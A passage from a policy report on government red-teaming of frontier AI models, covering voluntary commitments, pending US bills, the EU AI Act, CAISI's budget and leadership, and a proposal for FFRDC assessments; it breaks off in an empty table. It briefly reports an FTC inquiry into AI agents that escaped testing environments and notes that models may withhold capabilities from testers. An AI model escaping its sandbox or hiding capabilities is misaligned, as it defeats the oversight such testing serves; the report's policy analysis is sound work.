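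The text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. In Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested a similar progression, in which rules that the industry sets for itself might lead to some form of certification. The White House's SI Force, a body that handles AI policy, has since set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The deadline makes it easier to check whether companies have kept their promise.

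### What companies did about their 2023 promises

Earlier promises give some idea of what to expect. In 2023 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first was to red-team models, internally and with outsiders. The tests were to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber capabilities, autonomous control of systems, harm to society and wider national-security concerns.

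Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The three on red teaming were whether the company tested internally, whether it used external testers, and whether the tests covered every risk on the White House's list. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

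The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered all the listed risks. They were also the only companies that could show they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to their models.

The companies did worse on security. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting model weights, a commitment that included guarding against insiders. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but the individual scores support the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three security indicators and the other two that scored above zero met at most one each, which gives an average of about 17%.

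These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so a firm could have done thorough red teaming and received no credit because it kept the results private. Companies can also have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights. Some of them mostly don't develop models, so their low scores for protecting weights are less alarming. The study also can't separate the effect of the promises from what companies would have done anyway.

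That last problem is important because scores differed between groups of signatories. The first seven companies to sign, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the others 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the commitments mostly reflected which companies were already inclined to test, and did less to change what the others did.

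The paper recommends that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, suit each company's role in the industry, and be publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months after signing. By these criteria, the 2026 accord improves in one respect, because it names an external auditor and a board committee that outsiders could check for. It still has no public report, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center was among those who criticised its language as vague. A promise to maintain "robust internal controls" is about as hard to test as the 2023 promise to empower safety teams.

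### Testing as a condition of sale

A government can also set requirements as a customer. A company that wants a federal contract must accept its terms, and the executive branch can set many of those terms without waiting for Congress. MITRE made this case in a July 2024 memo, which offered four recommendations to whichever administration took office the following January.

1. **Require independent red teaming.** Independent parties would test high-risk AI systems before the executive branch acquired them, and again while agencies adopted and used them. NIST and other agencies would write standards requiring red teaming for the government and relevant contractors.
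2. **Lead by example.** Agencies would red-team their AI throughout its life, because updates bring new weaknesses. They would also keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of where a system's models and data came from and how developers trained them.
3. **Publish reports.** The administration would release red-team, testing and assurance reports where appropriate. It would also create a National AI Center of Excellence, with an information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) inside it, where companies and agencies could work on security risks together.
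4. **Treat AI security as an intelligence task.** Agencies would identify red-teaming experts inside and outside government, whose independent tests would show whether AI systems and their safeguards behaved properly. Their reports would feed the two new centres.

The memo came with a timetable.

| Deadline | What the administration would do |
|---|---|
| First 100 days | Survey the red-teaming capabilities of agencies and industry, and start to announce the coming requirements for agencies and contractors |
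| Six months | Order agencies to carry out independent red teaming and report on it; launch the national centre; name offices to oversee the reports |
| One year | Create the AI-ISAC and publish as much as possible through it; write red teaming into every agency's AI policy; have the national centre develop methods and standards |

Oversight would follow existing lines of authority. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would cover the intelligence agencies. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, would cover the Pentagon in consultation with its AI office. A joint group from NIST and the Commerce Department would cover civilian agencies. Testing would continue after the first year for as long as a system remained in use.

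MITRE was careful to describe a system that has been through red teaming and repairs as "safer" in the areas the team investigated, not safe in general. The memo is weaker on resources. It emphasises the need for proper funding to make red teaming effective, but does not discuss funding further because, it says, the administration already knows about the issue. Independently testing every high-risk system in the government would require many more skilled people than the agencies had, and six months was a short time to find them.

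Federal purchasing rules fall well short of the memo. The main government-wide rules are two memoranda that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. One requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess the system's likely impact, arrange an independent review and keep monitoring it, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. If the agency can't see the underlying model, it may test by sending queries and observing the answers. The second memorandum covers contracts and requires agencies to make sure they can evaluate a system's performance and risks while the contract runs. Neither requires an outside red team, so an agency could comply by running a set of ordinary test cases. The rules also exclude national security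 systems. The June 2026 memorandum on national security AI requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, but it leaves the methods to later guidance.

The government could use its contracts to require AI vendors to submit to independent red teaming. It has already set other conditions this way. In December 2025 the budget office told agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality when they buy language models.

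But a condition of sale applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, and usually only to the product on offer. It wouldn't cover a more powerful model that a developer kept for its own research, or a small developer that published its model's weights and had no federal customers. The government also has less bargaining power over developers of the most advanced models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president has told national security agencies to make these models broadly available to their staff. An agency under that instruction will be reluctant to turn away one of the few companies that make them.

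Purchasing rules are therefore best suited to the government's own AI tools. An agency controls the data and permissions in these tools, and it can delay adoption without stopping anyone else from using the model. If a tool fails a test, the agency doesn't buy it or switch it on until the vendor fixes it.

### Bills that would create a duty

A law can compel a company to take part even if it neither volunteers nor sells to the government. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, gave the main argument for such a law on the Senate floor in September 2026. He asked whether companies heading towards the biggest stock-market flotations in history would regulate themselves at the expense of the share price, Roll Call reported. His argument holds even if every executive acts in good faith, because if testing delays a launch by six weeks and a rival skips the test, the careful company loses customers.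 Requiring both to test removes that disadvantage.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, comes closest to a federal red-teaming law. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same general threshold as Biden's 2023 order. The Energy Department would run the programme. Its tests would include attacks by red teams with expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors, using jailbreaks at least as good as those expected in the real world. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request. Those that deployed a model without meeting these obligations would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

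Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill a company must take part, but its model doesn't have to reach any particular score. The department would give the developer a report on the results and, within about a year, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress extended it. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also argued in a newspaper article that month for mandatory national-security testing before deployment.

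A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, would set up a different body, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Because this is a minimum, unlike the 30-day maximum in Order 14409, a developer could not comply by handing over the model at the last moment. Developers would also have to put safety plans in place and report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

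On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call reported that he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing variety of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the country was in a race with China.

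Cruz was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Earlier that month, senators had been discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By the end of September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

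Under a duty of care, the developer has the initial burden of showing that its precautions were reasonable, and a good red-team exercise would be one way to do so. The duty is more flexible than a fixed list of tests, which could be out of date by the time an agency had written it. But a company and the commerce secretary may have quite different ideas of what is reasonable, and neither will know who is right until there is a dispute.

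Congress also had dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The Congressional Research Service points to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and to the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. Another bill would write CAISI into law. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

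Three stronger proposals were before Congress by December 4, 2026. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff had announced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with an evaluation programme for advanced AI and the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive.

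| Measure | Who is covered | What the government tests or receives | What can follow a bad result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Cyber benchmark; access for up to 30 days | Nothing specified | In operation; framework unpublished in September 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department tests, including red teaming | A report to the developer; fines are for not taking part | Introduced September 2025 |
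| Warner bill | Frontier developers | Access at least 45 days before release; safety plans | Enforcement of the board's standards | Cruz blocked quick passage, September 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | AI developers | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | The government could block a model | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
| SAFE AI and FRONTIER | Developers of advanced AI | Evaluations under a Commerce regulator | The regulator could block a model | Draft and revised bill, December 2026 |
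| MONITOR | Developers of advanced AI | Evaluations under a Commerce regulator | No approval, so no release | Announced by December 2026 |

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The European Union's duty

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold.

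A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they meet the legal duty in another way. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate a model. The code lets a company skip the outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators in good time and couldn't find any. The second exception is sensible given the shortage of experts, but it makes outside evaluation depend on the supply of testers. A government that wants outside red teaming to be routine may have to train testers or pay for them.

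Under Europe's scheme, unlike the American bills, the developer arranges and pays for the evaluation, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

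This arrangement lets a small public office oversee many developers, since it doesn't have to run every test. It works less well where tests depend on secrets, because a private evaluator in Brussels can't check a model's answers against classified weapons data. There is also little evidence yet on whether mandatory schemes do better than voluntary ones. Wang and colleagues made that point in 2025, when most policies of both kinds were very new, and the Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

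### A duty to be tested and a duty to pass

Much of the argument over these bills is about what happens after the test. A developer might accept a law that requires it to give a red team access but still oppose one that lets officials stop a release.

Under a licensing system such as MONITOR, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it, so unclear test results delay release. Under a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the government acts in time, so unclear results favour release. The choice between them depends on how often tests are inconclusive and how bad a mistaken release would be. Tests are often inconclusive at present, so a licensing office would have to either hold back harmless models for lack of proof or give models official approval that the evidence does not justify.

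Mandatory testing is a weak safeguard if the government cannot act on the results. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could find that a model gives amateurs serious help with a biological weapon and report this to the company, but it would have no power to delay the launch. Supporters could argue that the threat of lawsuits would deter most executives from releasing such a model. Relying on that threat is risky, though, especially when the report is secret and victims might never learn that it existed.

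If a bad result can stop a launch, the developer has a reason to show testers a tamer version of its model or to reveal as little as possible about its weaknesses. It has less reason to do so if the exercise is purely advisory. Secure access and independent testers can limit this problem, but they can't remove it.

The present evidence best supports a law that requires developers of the most capable models to submit them to testing, and lets the government delay a release only on a specific finding of serious danger. The finding should identify the attacker, the harm and how the model helped, so that the developer could fix the fault or dispute the result. Cruz's wish for independent judges would fit this approach, because a court could review such a finding much more easily than a general judgement that a model was unsafe. Licensing every advanced model would make more sense once testers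 could reliably tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

Congress could also phase in the duty, as Banerjee and Aarne propose doing over three years for exercises against developers' own systems. Voluntary exercises in the first stage would show how long a useful test takes and how often it gives a clear result. Lawmakers currently have to guess at both, which is why one proposal allows testers up to 30 days, another at least 45, and an abandoned draft 90.

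## Choosing who runs the programme

Government access to a model is of little use without people who can attack it. Five kinds of organisation could supply them: a civilian testing centre such as CAISI, the intelligence and defence agencies, the FFRDCs that work for agencies under contract, private security firms, and the AI developers themselves.

| Candidate | Skill | Clearance | Independence | Speed |
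|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Measuring AI; borrows weapons specialists | Some classified work, with other agencies' help | No commercial stake, but exposed to political pressure | Has agreements with companies, but few staff |
| NSA and defence agencies | Cyberattack and foreign intelligence | Full | No commercial stake, but they have their own uses for the models | Staff and secure computers in place |
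| FFRDCs | Cyber, weapons and engineering research | High | Free of developers' money, dependent on a sponsoring agency | Quick under an existing contract, slow if the centre is new |
| Private firms | Jailbreaks, software attacks, recruiting specialists | Varies | Depends on who else pays them | Quick |
| Developers | Know the model best | Few cleared staff | Least | Can test at any point in training |

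### What each candidate brings

Developers can examine a model at any point in its training, which outsiders can't, but they lose money when a test delays a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, since CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test some models themselves. Still, a government programme can't rely only on developers' results, because it has to be able to contradict them.

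A private firm can provide the government with expertise that an agency would take years to hire. Scale AI did so with the DualChem benchmark, which FedScoop describes as a tool to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. But Scale also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, so Scale has ties to the industry whose models it scores.

Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. Whatever the inquiry finds, outside testers run dangerous experiments too, and somebody has to supervise them, even if they are non-profits.

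The NSA has the people and the secure computers for cyber tests, and it wants the work. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key role in the new voluntary testing programme, although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so if a model under test found an unknown flaw in widely used software, the agency might prefer to exploit the flaw rather than report it. Developers with customers abroad may also hesitate to be seen handing unreleased models to a spy agency.

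FFRDCs are a middle option between government and industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that each must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it. Supporters expect this relationship to help the centres keep scarce experts, respond quickly and give objective advice. All but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs, and the government already relies on the model for its most secret weapons work.

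CAISI's advantage is that it can deal with companies openly. When it announced its May 2026 testing agreements, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the right home within government for such work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Microsoft belongs to the alliance and signed one of the agreements, so the praise comes from a group that represents a company CAISI tests. Still, it suggests that firms will cooperate with the centre, which a voluntary programme needs.

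### CAISI's money, staff and directors

CAISI has a small budget for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a specialist cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

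*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's budget office, lists a slightly higher figure for CAISI, $11.0 million, and a request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The money would pay for testing commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for studying advanced Chinese models. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the institute's AI work in 2026 and a request for 34 more.

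The same request would cut NIST's biotechnology programme by about a third, from $57.4 million to $38.0 million. Even if CAISI gains staff to run biological tests, it could have fewer colleagues at NIST who understand the biology.

The centre also has to promote the industry it tests. A March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, winning foreign acceptance for American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. A red team's report that an American model was dangerous would serve the last two aims but could damage the first two. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics doubted it could do both.

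CAISI's leadership has been unstable throughout 2026. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The White House forced him out three days after he started, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Slashdot (2026). The newspaper's anonymous sources said that officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not known beforehand that he had been selected.

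MeriTalk reported that his successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20 after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. The Commerce Department promised a new director "in the coming weeks", according to Quartz (2026), but in early November the centre still had no permanent head.

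The Burns episode shows a difficulty in staffing any government red team. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of those who do learned at a frontier developer. A rule barring former employees from testing their old company's models would deal with the conflict of interest, but excluding them from the centre altogether would leave it with very few qualified candidates.

### The reporting line to the White House

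Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics of the arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings on matters such as bioweapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the news agency she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such institutions. Others think being closer to the president could give a neglected office more prominence, and perhaps more money.

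The hope that the new arrangement will give CAISI more influence has some basis. A test result changes little if nobody with authority reads it, and an acting director who also runs the whole of NIST has limited time to press the centre's case. There is less reason to hope that it will bring more money, because the administration asked for the increase to $28 million months before the Associated Press described the arrangement, and Congress decides how much CAISI gets.

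The worry about independence is better supported, though much of the evidence predates the reporting line. The White House removed a director in April, when CAISI formally answered only to the Commerce Department. By June, the centre was said to be under orders to stop publishing its findings, and Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote about it to two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The centre's place inside NIST had evidently not prevented White House involvement.

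The greater danger of an informal line to the White House is that it leaves no record. If an official asked the staff to soften a finding, neither Congress nor the developer would know whom to question. The programme could have this influence with less risk if it had a formal right to brief the White House, with written reports that the relevant congressional committees could also read.

### The Super Intelligence Force

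The White House also has a newer AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. On October 4, 2026, Trump named four officials to lead it: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director.

Stan describes its job as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, a list that does not include testing. When Trump named its leaders, the force had no budget or legal authority, so it could not employ a red team or compel a company to accept one. Its main contribution to testing so far is the December 31 deadline for developers to hire external safety auditors.

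The force could still influence who does the testing. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) covers proposals by Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. One is to let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such an organisation, which writes rules for its members and disciplines them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator with legal powers, supervises it. The Super Intelligence Force has no comparable powers over AI companies.

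Ferguson's two roles also conflict, because he coordinates with OpenAI and Anthropic as a leader of the force while investigating them as head of the FTC. A company might withhold test results from the force for fear that they would reach the investigators.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

CAISI rests on a commerce secretary's decision, so a later secretary could rename, shrink or close it. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The June 2026 text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would keep the centre inside NIST. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified evaluations, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would also examine jailbreaks, model tampering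 and model theft, which red teams usually work on.

The bill would make the centre's relationship with the White House explicit. The centre's director would join any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months. But the bill gives the director no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so a future director could be removed as Burns was.

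The centre would have no power to regulate, and the director could choose whether to publish an evaluation. The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company provides. That should encourage developers to be frank, but it could also hinder regulation. If testers found that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, a regulator with the power to stop its release might have to prove the danger again from other evidence.

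The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, but postponed the debate over its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise up to $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The ceiling is below the $28 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure.

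Obernolte withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a limit on hiring. The bill lets the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules on recruitment and pay. Fifteen people could run a good programme in one subject, but would probably not be enough to cover cyber, chemistry, biology and nuclear weapons together. A broader House draft, which would also override state AI laws, would provide $300 million over three years and let the centre pay experts more than the usual federal limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

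### Britain's institute

Britain started earlier and spent more. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. It offered senior researchers up to about £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay. It also had access to the government's supercomputers.

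Like CAISI, the institute cannot make a company submit a model. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, so it can draw on secret expertise while remaining a civilian body that companies can talk to. The rescinded American memorandum of 2024 divided the work in a similar way, but the British civilian partner is large enough to run substantial tests of its own.

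The British case also complicates the argument about CAISI's reporting line. The taskforce answered to the prime minister from the start, and in 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. Closeness to the head of government brought money and attention, and the institute kept publishing. But it isn't insulated from politics. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also belongs to the ministry responsible for promoting British AI. Its main advantages over CAISI are a large budget and settled leadership, and the United States could copy both without changing CAISI's place in government.

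### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy non-profit, has proposed a different remedy, which is to remove the testing under Executive Order 14409 from the deciding agency's control. Mingyan (Iris) Liu, an FAS policy fellow, set out the plan in FAS's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on October 9, 2026. FAS also included the memo in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

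Liu objects that the order gives the NSA a part in building the classified benchmark and then lets its director decide which models meet the threshold. With no outsider to check the work, errors could go uncorrected. The NSA might classify a harmless model as a covered frontier model, delaying its developer and wasting the government's time, or it might fail to classify a dangerous one. Developers also have less reason to volunteer when they can't see the test or check that the agency treats every company alike.

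Power is less concentrated than this suggests. The Treasury and CISA build the benchmark together, and, as IAPS notes, the NSA's director must consult other officials before deciding. But none of them has to repeat the test. Suppose a model fails a hacking task because the testers stopped it after two hours, when it needed three. Officials who see only the score will agree that the model falls below the threshold. A separate assessor with the full record might notice that the result depended on the time limit.

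Under the proposal, FFRDCs would do the assessing and the agencies would keep the decision.

1. The agencies named in the order develop the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department gives the job to a suitable FFRDC, and the developer gives that centre access directly.
3. The centre runs the tests in an isolated environment and keeps complete logs. It may also check whether the safeguards withstand repeated jailbreaks.
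4. It sends a classified report to its sponsoring agency. For each standard, the result is "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold", and the report explains the methods and their limits.
5. The NSA's director reads the report and decides whether the model is a covered frontier model.

The jailbreak tests would add red teaming to a process that the order defines only as a benchmark. The "undetermined" category is also useful because it would prevent an inconclusive test from being counted as a clean one.

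Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four already do classified work. As a precedent, Liu cites the Software Engineering Institute, which helped create the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. The institute helped write the standard and train people in it, but private assessors inspect the contractors, so the case provides little evidence of how well FFRDCs would perform as testers.

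### The comparison with FedRAMP

The closer model is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services. Independent assessors examine a service and write a security report, and an agency official then decides whether to accept the risk. Liu wants the same separation for AI, with FFRDCs as the assessors and the NSA's director as the official.

The comparison holds for the separation of roles but fails in three other respects. First, a cloud company can read the security standards before its assessment, whereas a developer can't read a classified benchmark. Second, cloud companies choose and pay their assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. The FFRDC plan is better in this respect. Third, under FedRAMP's guidance, the first agency to give approval does not accept the risk for the whole government, so every other agency must make its own decision. Under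 Order 14409, one official decides for everyone, and nobody else reviews the decision for mistakes.

### Criteria for trusted partners

The other half of the proposal covers how to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, since the order sets no criteria. Early access is commercially valuable, so officials and developers could favour firms they already know over a small electricity company that needs it more.

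Liu points to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA founded in 2021 to bring government and industry together. It never published clear membership criteria, and its first members were mostly large firms such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. CISA's own advisory committee later told the agency to explain how organisations could join. To avoid a repeat, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, invite public comments and publish criteria such as these:

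- **Mission:** the organisation has contributed to a critical infrastructure sector and can name a specific use for early access.
- **Security:** it can protect its access to the model.
- **Public benefit:** the benefit to infrastructure security matches the commercial advantage it gains.
- **Accountability:** it oversees and logs its use of the model.

Officials could choose a firm that does business with the developer, but not because of that relationship. They would also review each partner periodically. This half of the plan is easier to adopt because it needs no classified work and, Liu estimates, would cost $2.5 million at first and less than $1 million a year afterwards. The security and mission tests seem workable, but matching public benefit to commercial advantage would be much harder because neither has an obvious measure.

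### What the assessments would cost

Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year of the FFRDC assessments and $20–50 million for each year after that. If the money isn't available, the Defense Department could start with a smaller one-year pilot. The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years annually: 20–30 for running evaluations, 12–18 for secure computing and isolated networks, and 6–10 for writing reports. That is less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years of FFRDC work that Congress allows the department. Liu calls the staffing figures very general and hypothetical, and says only the department and the centres could produce a firm estimate.

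Those staff would carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year, with each taking roughly one staff-year. About a dozen people would have to work on an evaluation at once to finish it within the order's 30-day window. Coordinating with another organisation would also take time, which the proposal justifies as necessary for credibility.

| Plan | Money per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | $10–11 million |
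| CAISI under the committee's bill | Up to $20 million |
| CAISI under the administration's 2027 request | $28 million |
| CAISI under Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | Up to $100 million |
| CAISI under the broader House draft | $100 million on average |
| British institute, from the Associated Press's ratio | About $80 million |
| FFRDC assessments | $30–75 million, then $20–50 million |

Liu prefers FFRDCs to CAISI partly because CAISI has too little money and too few staff to test models within 30 days. But the first year of the FFRDC plan would cost three to seven times CAISI's present budget, and Congress could remove this objection by giving that money to CAISI instead. Liu's stronger reason is that the order keeps authority with national-security agencies, and CAISI isn't one of them.

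### How independent FFRDCs are

FFRDCs are well protected from pressure by developers. Their sponsors fund them and restrict their outside work, so an AI company can't offer one a lucrative contract in return for a favourable report. Liu concludes that the centres have no stake in the result.

The centres do have a stake in their relationship with the sponsor. Under this plan the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose a centre for each job, pay it and receive its report. The NSA itself sponsors one of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that hoped for more work would have little reason to distort a model's score, but some reason not to tell the NSA that the agency's benchmark was badly designed.

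The pipeline gives the centre little opportunity to do so anyway. The centre measures models against a benchmark that the agencies have already written. If the benchmark tests only whether a model can find software flaws, and not whether it can trick employees into revealing passwords, even an honest, expert assessor will report that a dangerous model falls below the threshold. Separating the tester from the decision-maker catches mistakes in applying a standard, but somebody needs the right to challenge the standard itself to catch mistakes in it.

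Liu concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" and mentions GAO's concerns about weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition, and centres expanding beyond their purpose. Liu treats these as problems of cost and governance that do little to affect technical quality. That is fair as far as skill goes, but governance matters more when a centre is hired for its independence.

A civilian sponsor would help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new Commerce Department FFRDC that could compete with industry for staff and would develop ways to evaluate models. Creating one would take time, but Commerce may not have to wait. The National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which NIST set up in 2014 and MITRE runs, could assess models for CAISI under an existing arrangement if it had enough cleared staff and secure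 computing.

For classified cyber tests, the better version of the plan would have Commerce commission the assessment. The centre could criticise the benchmark as well as score the model, and would send its report to the NSA and CAISI at the same time. The NSA's director could still make the decision, but would have to give reasons for departing from a report that Commerce had paid for and read.

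## Securing access to models and protecting what is shared

Testers can find only the problems that their access lets them reach. A team with an ordinary account can try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help, but if the chatbot refuses, the team can't tell whether the chatbot lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Deeper access lets testers answer more questions but puts more of the developer's property at risk, so the right level depends on what the test is meant to find out.

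### The ladder of access

| Access | What testers can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
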